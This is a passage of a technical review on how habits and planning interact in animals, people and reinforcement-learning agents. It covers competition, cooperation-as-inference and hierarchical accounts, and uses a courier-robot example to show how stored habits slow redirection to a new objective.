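They solved the swapped mazes with three changes to the search. They set c to 0, which removes the prior from the selection rule and makes the search follow the highest values deep into the maze. They kept the useful part of the search tree from one move to the next. They also blocked any action that led back to a square already on the path. With all three changes, the agent did well even with few simulations, but without the block on loops it scored close to zero. An agent with outdated values may therefore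 gain more from searching differently than from searching longer. Blocking loops requires recognising repeated states, which is easy on a small grid but harder for a robot. The experiment also changed only the maze and left the reward the same.

### Planners that have no policy prior

A planner without a learned policy or value function has no stored preference among actions, so an operator can change its goal directly. Many such planners use the cross-entropy method. They sample a batch of action sequences, predict where each would lead, keep the best few, and sample new sequences near those. After several rounds, the agent carries out the first part of the best sequence and plans again.

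*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind, built to learn a series of tasks in one simulated world. The world responds to actions the same way in every task, so the agent keeps a single world model, and its planner accepts any reward function. The agent learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, and outperformed agents that used deep world models with the same kind of planner. The courier robot that only plans, and so changes routes at once, is a simple version of this design.

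Other agents receive the goal as an image. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method that trains a world model on recordings without rewards. Once the model is trained, the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal image in the model's compressed representation. The operator can give the agent a new objective by supplying a new image.

An agent given a new goal may still fail to reach it. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a planner can stand still forever, even if its predictions are perfect and it always finds the best short sequence of actions. This can happen because the planner scores each sequence by how close the result is to the final goal, and the only route may begin by leading away from that goal.

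Their proof uses an agent on the curve y = x², with the goal at x = 2. The agent can move only toward higher x, by at most 0.625 in one planned sequence. Its squared distance from the goal is

D(x) = (x − 2)² + (x² − 4)²

At x = −1.5 this is 15.3. The longest possible move, to x = −0.875, raises it to 18.7, and every shorter move also raises it, so the best-scoring plan is to stay put. Yet six moves along the curve would reach the goal, and the planner would make them if it aimed at a series of nearby points instead.

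Liu and colleagues then tested this remedy on four simulated tasks, such as pushing an object into position, using world models with fixed weights. Their method searches recorded behaviour for a stretch that starts near the current image and ends near the goal, then plans toward the image five steps into that stretch. Average success rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. Two rounds of search toward such an image outperformed 30 rounds toward the final goal on every task. In the pushing task, all 89 successful attempts included a detour, while 100 of the 125 failures with the original scoring had stalled.

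Stored behaviour still helps this planner, but by suggesting where to aim instead of which action to take. The planner can therefore use recordings made for an old objective if they pass near the new goal. When recorded actions were also available, copying them worked about as well as using the model to choose among them, with success rates of 83.0% and 83.8%. When the researchers moved the agent slightly off its recorded starting point, copying succeeded 65.6% of the time and choosing with the model 72.3%. These tests favoured the method because the agent knew how many steps the goal had been from the start in the original recording. Goals unlike anything in the recordings would be harder to reach.

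A planner without a fallback policy also depends heavily on its world model. Wang and colleagues found that when the model stayed fixed, changes in the shape or appearance of objects could make plans fail. Updating the model slightly after each action nearly doubled success with objects of unfamiliar shapes. But a model that learns only from the agent's own actions can become accurate about those actions while remaining wrong about the ones that would reach the goal.

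Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, addressed this with optimistic updates, which reduce the model's error on what the agent has observed and also adjust the model so that it predicts the plans under consideration will end closer to the goal. When only the part of the model that predicts future states was updated, optimistic updates raised the success rate under changed conditions by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for updates that only improved predictions. On a navigation task with distorted images, both kinds of update made the agent less successful than not updating the model.

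## Cooperation as inference: amortized answers and default policies

A learned policy can give a planner a default answer as well as suggest where to search. In another version of the cooperation account, habits and planning are two ways of finding the action that is probably right. Planning works out the answer for the current case, while a habit supplies one learned from earlier cases. The planner can start from the habit's answer or override it, but overriding it incurs a penalty. The mathematics comes from statistical inference, which calculates how probable something unknown is, given what is known.

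### Reusing earlier answers

Most inference algorithms are memoryless, so they compute every answer afresh, even if they have just answered the same question. Amortized inference trains a network to give the answers directly, which lets the computation done in training be reused for many later questions.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people reuse answers in a similar way. They told 146 people that an enemy was bribing the officers of an army. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if his superior had defected, and a 30% chance otherwise. The simple question was whether a mid-ranking officer had defected, given what two of his subordinates had done. The harder question was whether the general had defected, given the behaviour of the same two subordinates and of another mid-ranking officer. Answering the simple question is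 one step in answering the harder one.

The researchers used each person's simple answer to predict that person's harder answer. The predictions correlated with the real answers when the simple question came first (r = 0.28), but not when it came later (r = −0.11). In a second experiment, asking the simple question first made people faster at the harder one, relative to a comparison question. Reusing the first answer saves time, but it also carries any mistake in that answer into the second.

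A neural network can reuse past work more broadly, because it also answers questions it has never seen. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, set out how training such a network differs from solving each case separately. If F(x, s) measures how good answer x is in situation s, the two methods are roughly:

separate inference: choose the x that maximises F(x, s) for the current s

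amortized inference: choose the network weights φ that maximise the average of F(f_φ(s), s) over the training situations

Here f_φ(s) is the network's answer. Because training improves only average performance, a network of limited size does best by being accurate on common cases, and nothing corrects its answers to cases that never came up. Its errors therefore depend on the cases it was trained on. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, use this to explain why people sometimes give too little weight to new data and sometimes too little to prior probabilities. They could produce either error by changing the mix of questions people received.

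### Language models that answer without reasoning

Developers of language models amortize on purpose. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so developers train a faster model to imitate the reasoning model's best solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this long-to-short distillation. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) compares the reasoning tokens to working memory, in which a model carries out a skill before the skill moves into its weights.

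Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, observed this in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. One task was to add as many as 25 numbers, with the total wrapping around to zero at a limit, as on a clock face. Networks trained only on the final totals failed. Networks that also saw every running total succeeded, even on sequences sampled differently from those in training. The researchers then removed the running totals from the training examples one at a time, until the network gave the final total directly. Many networks stayed accurate on familiar kinds of sequence but got steadily worse on the unfamiliar kind. Even a network with one layer could learn to answer directly, so it can't have been running through the original steps layer by layer. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that such networks learn shortcuts.

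Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, found a sharper drop in the small model Qwen3-4B. The task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points matched. In one method, the model learned to copy solutions it had reached by reasoning, with all or part of the reasoning removed. In the other, called masked self-distillation, the model wrote its own answers, and a fixed copy of the model, given some or all of the reasoning, supplied the target probabilities. Both methods trained only on graphs that needed three or four colours.

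| Model | Graphs like those in training | Graphs needing six colours | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | 92% | 45% | 94% |
| Copying, no reasoning left | 88.7% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Copying, 70% of reasoning removed | 94.2% | 52.7% | 68.5% |
| Self-distillation, no reasoning left | 11.5% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Self-distillation, 70% of reasoning removed | 97.5% | 79.5% | 87.7% |

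Copied direct answers were nearly as accurate as reasoning on familiar graphs, but their accuracy collapsed on everything else. Self-distillation never taught the model to colour graphs without any reasoning, but it worked very well when some reasoning remained. When Kalwar and colleagues trained the model on school mathematics instead, removing all the reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly, and the model scored about 92% with an eighth of the tokens. Its solutions were still nearly 300 tokens long, compared with about 70 for the direct graph answers, so they may have contained some working.

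Switching reasoning off in an ordinary model can also distort how it weighs evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that three models answering directly weighed a record of 64 observations as if it contained only 17 to 30. After reasoning, they weighed it as if it contained 58 to 67. One remedy is to keep both kinds of answer available. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) describes a system with one set of model weights for direct answers and another for explicit reasoning, which kept an advantage on harder mathematics.

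These experiments varied the problems but kept the objective the same. Changing the objective can also make a familiar situation a new case for the network, because it has never learned which answer is right there under the changed objective.

### Planning as inference

To treat planning as inference, suppose that things will turn out well and ask which action probably led there. Millidge and colleagues describe the usual way to do this, which adds a variable O that equals 1 when an action is "optimal":

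P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β)

Here r is the reward and β is a positive number that sets how strongly rewards affect the answer. For the result to be a probability, no reward can be above zero, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing how the actions compare. Bayes' rule then gives

P(a | s, O = 1) ∝ P(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(a | s) is the probability of the action before rewards are considered. Researchers often make this probability equal for all actions, but if it reflects past behaviour instead, it acts as a habit.

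*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that, for sequences of actions, a generalised form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact inference when the results of actions are certain. When results are partly random, it is equivalent to variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a manageable set of distributions. The approximation keeps the world's probabilities fixed, because otherwise assuming that things turn out well would lead the agent to expect good luck.

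A planner carries out this inference afresh in each situation, while a trained policy network is its amortized form. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) combined the two in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, where the policy proposes a distribution over action sequences and the planner refines it. They tested the design on a simulated point that had to pass through a hole in a wall. Early in training, the policy's guesses were vague and the planner largely determined the result. By the end, the guesses were so precise that planning hardly changed them. Control thus passed from planning to habit without a separate arbiter. Such precise guesses could make the agent harder to redirect, because if its objective changed, the planner would start from a narrow range of actions around the old answer.

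### The penalty for leaving a default

The same rule for choosing actions follows from putting a price on unusual behaviour. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose that the brain has a default policy π₀ and pays a cost for departing from it. In a single choice, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β × KL(π, π₀)

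where Q(a) is the value of action a and β now sets the size of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) ÷ Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for Q(a) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

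β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero, and equals zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each action a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(value/β).

A small penalty leaves the agent free to take the most valuable action, and a large one keeps it near the default. Piray and Daw use this graded bias to explain occasional slips. A purely cached system explains them less well because it would repeat the habitual action every time.

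A default can also make replanning easier. In Piray and Daw's model, the brain stores a map of how close each state is to every other under the default policy. The map doesn't depend on current goals, so when the rewards at the possible end points change, one linear calculation combines it with the new rewards to give new values for all the other states. In simulations on a seven-level decision tree, the method found near-optimal paths. However, these simulations used a default that treated every move as equally likely, so they didn't test how well the method replans when practice has shaped the default.

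### A simple network and a richer one

Piray and Daw's model doesn't explain why a default should come to resemble a habit. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, derive this from the minimum description length principle. The principle holds that the best model of some data is the one that makes the total description shortest, counting both the model and the data's departures from it. They treat the agent's behaviour as the data and the default policy as the model, and train both policies to maximise

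expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π given π₀)]

L(π₀) is the complexity of the default, L(π given π₀) is the KL penalty for departing from it, and λ weights both. Both policies are neural networks with the same size and inputs. Training adds noise to the default network's connections and favours as much noise as possible, which limits the information they can hold. The default therefore learns common behaviour that is simple to describe, and π, which can hold more information, overrides it when the situation requires different behaviour.

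Moskovitz and colleagues compared the trained agent with findings from several areas of psychology:

| Finding in people or animals | Result in the simulated agent |
|---|---|
| Some patients with prefrontal damage go to familiar places instead of the one requested | Without the richer network, the agent always went to the more common goal |
| People are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour | The default followed the word, and the richer network departed from it most on these trials |
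| Choices in two-step tasks mix model-based and model-free patterns | The networks separated the two patterns under some settings and mixed them under most |
| Overtrained animals keep responding after contingency degradation | Longer training made the agent persist for longer, but less so without the default network |
| People often decide on the basis of one feature | The agent did too, but weighed more features when the penalty was smaller |

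One principle accounts for a wide range of results here, but the comparisons are qualitative. The evidence on contingency degradation is also weaker in people than in animals. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which people with three days of extra training reduced their responding as much as people with less training.

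In the simulations, an agent trained with the description-length terms learned to reach some locations in a grid, then found shortest paths to new ones in fewer trials than an agent trained without those terms. Its default policy had stored what the tasks had in common and did not depend on the current goal. The agent still needed some trials for the new locations because its richer network is a learned policy, not a planner with a list of what each outcome is worth.

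### Habits and goals as two estimates of one intention

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, built an agent that searches for a way to reach its current goal. Its behaviour depends on an "intention", a set of four numbers that a policy network turns into movement. The habit system estimates the intention from what the agent sees. The goal-directed system also takes a goal, such as an image of the destination, and searches for an intention that minimises

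prediction error + KL(goal-directed intention, habitual intention)

The first term is low when the agent predicts that the intention will lead to the goal. The second term keeps the search close to habit. The agent then averages the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, 1/σ², where σ is the estimate's standard deviation. If the habitual estimate has half the standard deviation of the goal-directed one, it gets 80% of the weight. The search also stops early once the combined estimate is precise enough, so the agent plans less when its habitual estimate is precise.

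Han and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated T-shaped maze, which it saw through a camera. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. After training, they removed the reward from the left exit and changed the goal image to the right exit. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly shifted to the right within the first two trials. The shift was weaker after 160,000 or 320,000 steps, as in overtrained rats. Some agents headed left first and then turned back. Unlike rats in a standard devaluation test, the agents could learn from reward during these trials.

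Longer training also delayed full recovery, partly because the old habit persisted. After the change, the agents with the most training became less certain of their habits and relied more on their goals. But their goal-directed system was also slow to adapt, possibly because the KL term had tied it to the old habit. Giving the planner more control might therefore not be enough to redirect such an agent.

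In another experiment, both exits gave the same reward, so the agents learned habits that led to either one. Han and colleagues then stopped all learning and set new goals, such as reaching a place shown in an image or seeing as much red as possible. The agents usually succeeded because the search could choose among movements they had already learned. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may fail to reach places its habits don't cover. Varied habits can thus help an agent pursue a new goal, but the KL term can hold back an agent that has practised only one route.

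### The courier with a default policy

Suppose practice has given the courier robot a default probability of 0.99 for the left route and 0.01 for the right. The operator announces that deliveries on the left now earn nothing, and the planner correctly values the routes at 0 and 6. With β = 1, the default-policy rule gives

left: 0.99 × exp(0) = 0.99
right: 0.01 × exp(6) = 4.03

The robot goes right with probability 4.03 ÷ 5.02 = 0.80. With β = 2, the figure for right is 0.01 × exp(3) = 0.20, and the probability falls to 0.17. The planner has the correct values in both cases, but the larger penalty for leaving the default usually keeps the robot from going right. Right is the more likely choice only when β is below about 1.3.

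If the default never changed, a robot with β = 2 would keep going left on 83% of trips. Suppose instead that after each trip the default moves a tenth of the way toward the policy the robot has just used:

| β | Probability of going right on the first trip | First trip on which right is more likely than left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 13 |

The penalty for leaving the default policy therefore determines how long the old behaviour lasts, even when the planner's answer has been correct from the start.

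The amount of past practice can also affect how quickly a default changes. *Everything is connected* describes a model of habits in which a policy gains one count each time the agent chooses it, whatever the outcome, and the counts determine the default. A robot with 99 counts for left and 1 for right has the same default as one with 990 and 10. With β = 2, the first robot becomes more likely to go right on about the 15th trip, while the second takes about ten times as many trips. The model reproduces the effect of overtraining that a cached value does not capture, because extra practice keeps adding counts after the probability has stopped rising.

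The robot can also respond when a reward improves, which an arbiter relying on prediction errors could miss. If the left route still earns 10 and the right now earns 20, a robot with β = 2 and the original default goes right with probability 0.60 on its first trip. The default-policy rule depends only on the difference between the planner's values, so a gain on the right has the same effect as an equal loss on the left.

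An operator could speed up the change by lowering β when announcing a new objective. But a low β also gives errors in the planner's values more influence, so this works best when the planner can evaluate the new objective accurately.

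## The hierarchy account: goals that select habits, and habits that select goals

In the hierarchy account, either habit or planning selects a goal or a routine, and the other works out or carries out the steps. In the competition and cooperation accounts, both work on the same choice of what to do next. The idea of a hierarchy is old. According to *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, William James thought that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to choose and start habitual sequences of action.

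A hierarchy makes long plans manageable. If the courier robot has learned routines that each take it past five junctions, and it chooses between two routines each time, it can plan a trip past 20 junctions by comparing 2^4 = 16 plans instead of more than a million routes. But the best route may not be among those 16.

### Habits as action sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed that a habit is a series of actions that practice has joined into a single unit, and that a goal-directed system decides when to start it. In their example, someone chooses between a restaurant on this side of the road and one on the other side. Choosing the far one starts the habit of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing. When the sequence ends, the goal-directed system takes over again and chooses from the menu.

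On this view, the planner represents how often the whole sequence ends in reward, but not what each step produces. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) explain in *Habits as action sequences* that this leads to planning mistakes. If an outcome in the middle of a sequence loses its value, the sequence's value stays the same and the planner keeps choosing it. Sequences also lead to slips, because each action follows the last regardless of what happens in between. Monkeys trained to press a series of buttons for a reward pressed all of them even when the reward arrived partway through.

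After pressing a lever, a rat goes to the food tray, eats, and returns to the lever. With enough repetition, visiting the tray and pressing again may become one unit, with the food in the middle. An aversion to the food would then leave that unit's value unchanged, and the rat would go on pressing.

The sequence account would also explain why rats that press two levers for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation. After visiting the tray, such a rat might go to either lever, so no fixed sequence forms. Keramati and colleagues instead proposed that planning stays useful because the two foods are worth about the same. An experimenter could compare the explanations by making one food much better while continually changing which lever was available. A habit should form if Keramati and colleagues are right, but not if the sequence account is.

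Dezfouli and colleagues also worked out when it is worth joining two actions into a sequence. The reward an agent loses by not checking what happens between the actions equals the average prediction error that the second action produces. Where this error is small, the agent can safely join them. Long training in an unchanging environment is therefore likely to produce sequences, but using them loses reward when the environment or the objective changes.

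### Evidence from two choices in a row

Dezfouli and Balleine tested their proposal on 15 people, who each made 270 pairs of choices. A person pressed key A or B to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed A or B again to play it. On the first press, each key brought up its usual machine 70% of the time and the other machine the rest of the time. On the second press, each key on each machine paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed at random.

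Suppose someone presses A, gets the machine that B usually brings up, presses B and wins. A planner would start the next trial with B, because B is more likely to bring up that machine again. People showed some sign of doing this, but winning also made them more likely to repeat A. Daw, Gershman and colleagues had attributed this kind of repetition to a cached value for A. Dezfouli and Balleine suggested that the win had instead strengthened the sequence "A, then B", whose value doesn't depend on which machine came up.

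The next trial can distinguish the two explanations. If the person presses A again and gets the other machine, a sequence of A then B gives a reason to press B next, but a cached value for A does not, because the odds on the two machines are unrelated. After a win, people who repeated their first key also tended to repeat their second, even on a different machine, while people who switched their first key did not. The tendency appeared only when the second press came within 0.437 seconds, which suggests that people had already decided on it. Models with sequences also fitted the choices better than models with cached values and an arbiter.

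These response times matter for defining habit because researchers have lacked a positive definition and have instead identified habits by their insensitivity to consequences (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019, *Hierarchical Action Control*). The sequence account adds two positive signs: the actions come quickly, and each follows the last regardless of feedback.

However, the study was small, and Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that cached values could operate alongside sequences. Later experiments designed to separate the two found evidence for both. People can also leave a sequence partway through. In Wagner and colleagues' experiment, people often chose the better key even when a practised 12-step sequence led to the worse one. Dezfouli and colleagues' account allows for this because the planner can stop a sequence already running.

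They also tested the account in 20 rats that had earned about 450 portions of sugar solution, enough training to make pressing a habit. Half the rats then acquired an aversion to the sugar. In an unrewarded test, both groups pressed equally often for the first five minutes, but the rats with the aversion pressed less during the last five. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the sequences had broken up into single actions. But Keramati and colleagues' simulated rats also returned to planning during an unrewarded test, and their model has no sequences, so the result doesn't favour either account.

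Recordings and lesions give independent support for the hierarchy account. Neurons in the dorsolateral striatum mark the beginning and end of practised sequences, and silencing the region can disrupt those sequences. Damaging or silencing it also makes overtrained animals sensitive to devaluation again. If habits are sequences, it makes sense that one region would be involved in both sequences and insensitivity to devaluation, whereas the cached-value account would need a separate explanation for the overlap.

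### When habit selects the goal

Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed the reverse arrangement in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). Habit selects a goal with little computation, and planning then finds a way to reach it. A commuter whose office has moved might set out for the old building out of habit, but still plan a route around a closed road.

In their experiment, different actions usually led to the same intermediate state, which could therefore serve as a goal. Occasionally an action led by chance to an unrelated state. A reward there gave no information about which goal was better, but it still made people more likely to pursue the same goal on the next trial, even when they had to use a different action. A cached value for the first action can't explain this, and a correct planner would have ignored the reward. Apparently the reward had strengthened the tendency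 to choose that goal.

Habit may also influence goals less directly, by determining which options a person considers. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, report eight experiments in which options that had generally been valuable in the past came to mind first. People then chose among them using values specific to the situation. Options with a high past value came to mind even when they were unsuitable for the task. Someone who plans carefully may therefore fail to consider a new goal.

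Some standard tests would miss a habit of selecting a goal. Under contingency degradation, the planner finds another way to reach the same outcome, so the behaviour looks flexible. The habit can be detected only when the outcome loses its value.

### Loops and shortcuts

The brain may have more than two levels of control. In 2025, Fred Hamker, Javier Baladron and Lieneke Janssen proposed that behaviour lies on a continuum from goal-directed to habitual. Their proposal, described in Chemnitz University of Technology's *How loops and shortcuts in the brain could be shaping our behavior*, centres on loops that connect the cortex with the thalamus and the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum.

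In these models, each loop selects an objective and passes it to the next. *The contribution of the basal ganglia and cerebellum to motor learning* gives the example of a thirsty person. One loop registers the need for water, another selects a glass to reach for, a third converts that choice into a target position for the hand, and the last selects a movement. The target position doesn't depend on why the person wants the glass, so the lower loops can serve many goals.

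With practice, the brain also develops shortcuts from the cortex to the thalamus that bypass some of the loops. As these shortcuts form, behaviour becomes more habitual and less goal-directed. *Enhanced habit formation in Tourette patients explained by shortcut modulation* uses a computer model to attribute stronger habits in people with Tourette syndrome to changes in these shortcuts.

The effect of a new goal should then depend on which loop a shortcut bypasses. A shortcut from seeing the glass to moving the arm would bypass the loop that registers thirst, so the person might reach for the glass when not thirsty. A shortcut lower in the hierarchy would speed up the movement without affecting the choice of goal. Hamker and colleagues suggest that habit-like shortcuts could also save energy in AI models. If those shortcuts bypassed the part of the model that represents the goal, the model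 would be harder to redirect.

### Options and their outcome models

Reinforcement learning has a formal counterpart to the stored routine. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in 1999 as the option, a multi-step behaviour that an agent chooses as one unit. An option has three parts:

- starting conditions: the states in which the agent can begin the option;
- an internal policy, π(a | s): the probability of each action while the option runs;
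- a stopping rule, β(s): the probability that the option ends in state s.

An option's internal policy can respond to each new state, so an option for driving down a street can include steering around a parked car. Dezfouli and Balleine's sequences are a more rigid kind of option, in which the actions don't change in response to what happens along the way.

To plan with options, an agent needs a model of what each one leads to. If option o starts in state s and lasts k steps, its outcome model has two parts:

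R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k]

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ γ^k × P(o stops in s′ after k steps), summed over k

R is the reward the agent expects to collect while the option runs. P describes where the option is likely to stop, with later stops discounted. The value of choosing the option is then

Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′), summed over the states s′

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The planner can skip the individual steps, because the outcome model summarises them.

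This summary reproduces the planning mistake that Dezfouli and colleagues describe. R combines all the rewards received during the option into one number, so the planner can't correct it after learning that one of them has become worthless. The planner can recompute V, which covers the rewards that come after the option ends. Whether an agent responds to a devalued outcome can therefore depend on where its options end.

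An agent can also interrupt an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh's rule is to stop whenever

V(s) > Q(s, o)

where V(s) is now the value of choosing afresh in the current state and Q(s, o) is the value of carrying on. They proved that, with accurate values, interrupting in this way never lowers the expected reward. But the agent has to compare the two values at every step, which uses some of the computation that the option was meant to save.

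### The courier on a four-step route

Suppose each of the courier's routes now takes four steps, and the payment of 10 or 6 comes on the last one. The robot has one option for each route and can always return to the junction the way it came. With γ = 0.9, the left route is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3 at the junction and the right route is worth 6 × 0.9³ = 4.4.

If the operator cancels the left delivery before the robot chooses, a planner that records where each option ends can look up the new payment. Going left would now take four steps out, four back and four along the right route, so it is worth only 6 × 0.9¹¹ = 1.9. The robot immediately goes right, without retraining its driving skills. But if the outcome model had merged the payment into R, the planner would still value the left route at 7.3.

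Suppose instead that the operator cancels the delivery after the first step. Finishing the left route would now bring the payment of 6 on the 11th step from there, for a value of 2.1, while turning back would bring it on the fifth step, for a value of 3.9. An interruptible option stops at this point, but an uninterruptible one runs for three more useless steps, even if the planner already has the correct values.

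| When the left delivery is cancelled | Design | What the robot does | Steps until it earns 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Planner over options, payment looked up | goes right | 4 |
| Before the choice | Planner over options, payment merged into R | goes left | at least 12 |
| Before the choice | Habit selects the destination | plans a way to the left address | at least 12 |
| After one step | Interruptible option | turns back | 5 |
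| After one step | Uninterruptible option | finishes the left route | 11 |

The robot that selects its destination by habit would be the hardest to diagnose. If a road were closed, it would find the best detour to an address where nobody wanted a delivery, and an observer might conclude from the detour that the robot was flexible. Some trained reinforcement learning agents also competently pursue an old goal in this way. Giving the planner more weight, which helps in the competition account, would not redirect this robot, because the planner already controls the route. A better planner would only make it reach the wrong address more reliably. The operator would have to change whatever selects the destination, and retraining the robot's driving might not change that.

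### Options in recent agents

Someone has to supply an agent's options, or the agent has to discover them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) defines option discovery as specifying all three parts of each option, which has long been difficult. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that a network can develop something like options just by learning to predict actions. They trained sequence models, such as transformers, on recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The recordings did not label the locations as goals, but in the grid version of the task a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to identify which goal an agent was heading for.

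Kobayashi and colleagues then fixed the model's weights and trained a second network to steer its internal activity with a code z:

z_t = β_t × (newly proposed code) + (1 − β_t) × z_(t−1)

When β_t is near 0, the current code stays in place and the model continues toward the same location. When β_t is near 1, a new code replaces it, so β_t works as a learned stopping rule. The second network learned to switch codes when the agents in the recordings changed goals, without labels marking those changes.

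The final test used longer tasks that combined the locations in new orders and gave a reward only at the end. Choosing single actions at random from the trained model would succeed about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Training only the choice of codes led to a high success rate. The method failed if the original model was not held fixed while the second network trained. Stored behaviour thus made the new tasks much easier to learn, though they all combined familiar goals.

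Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, built an agent that learns options together with a model of which goals each option will achieve. When they moved the agent to an unfamiliar starting point in the Atari game Private Eye, it reached three previously learned goals in 2%, 1% and 26% of attempts. It then learned one more option, which took it back to the usual start. Its old options still worked from there, so it reached all three goals every time without further training.

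Options supplied by people can also help language model agents. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, wrote 78 skills for the dungeon game NetHack, such as exploring or fighting, and tested them with 14 models:

| What the model could choose | Average progress through the game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 0.69% | $4.35 |
| Skills | 1.98% | $0.59 |
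| Both | 1.88% | $1.36 |

Keeping single actions available cost more but let the agents act when no skill fitted. In one game, a guard wanted the agent to drop its gold, which none of the skills could do. After several failed attempts with skills, GPT-5 used single actions to drop the gold and leave, then went back to the exploring skill. When Cupiał and colleagues removed groups of skills, agents that had both skills and single actions generally lost less performance. A new objective could leave similar gaps if it requires something the old skills don't cover.

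These skills stop when they finish or when something unexpected happens, such as the agent losing health. The language model gets control back only then, so an operator's message that arrived while a skill was running would have to wait unless the stopping rule also covered messages.

*LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stores whole language model agents as options. A main agent divides a software problem into parts, gives each part to a stored or newly created agent, and keeps new agents that pass a check on their results. This system solved 60.3% of 150 problems, compared with 57.3% and 49.3% for two other systems using the same model. The evidence that reuse caused the improvement is weak, because the system solved 30 of 50 problems with its library of agents and 24 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The library could also go out of date, because an agent that passed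 its check under old requirements stays available until a later check or lack of use removes it.

Systems also differ in how they run a stored skill. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compares loading a skill's instructions into the main agent's context with giving the task to a separate subagent that starts with an empty context. Subagents keep the main context from filling up, but coordinating them takes extra tokens. They also add a step when the objective changes. If an operator cancels a task, the main agent has to tell the subagent, which may otherwise keep working from its original instructions.

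## The objection that habits and trained networks do not fit the two-system picture

The competition, cooperation and hierarchy accounts differ on how habit and planning fit together, but all of them treat the two as separate kinds of control. In many of the models built on these accounts, a habit is also a cached value. Some critics argue that habits contain no values, and others that the usual tests on people can't tell the two kinds of control apart. Artificial networks give another reason to doubt the separation, because a single network trained without a model of its environment can end up planning.

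### Habits without values

A cached value rises when an action pays and falls when it doesn't. An older view, which William James held, is that habits grow through repetition alone. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this view into a model in a 2019 paper, *Habits Without Values*. In the summary by the University of Warwick (2019), habits are a product of our previous actions, though the desire for the best outcome can sometimes override them. The model's learning rule amounts to

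H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [taken − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in situation s, and α is a learning rate. "Taken" is 1 for the action the animal has just performed and 0 for every other action. The rule does not include reward, so performing an action strengthens the habit even when the result is bad. The habit also strengthens regardless of which system chose the action, so a goal-directed system that keeps making the same choice trains the habit system to make it too.

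In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate an agent whose rewards change. At first, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. After 1,000 trials the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed system soon preferred B, but the habit system began to favour B only after the agent had been choosing it consistently. An arbiter gave the goal-directed system less weight as the habit grew and more weight again after the swap.

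The courier example shows how this differs from a cached value. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to planned values and habit strengths, planned values are scaled so that the old reward of 10 counts as 1, and α is 0.01. If the robot always goes left in training, its habit of going left has a strength of 0.33 after 40 trips and 0.91 after 240. Deliveries on the left then become worthless. The right route scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, while the left scores 0.17 after 40 training trips and 0.46 after 240. The robot therefore switches to the right immediately if it trained for 40 trips, but still goes left if it trained for 240.

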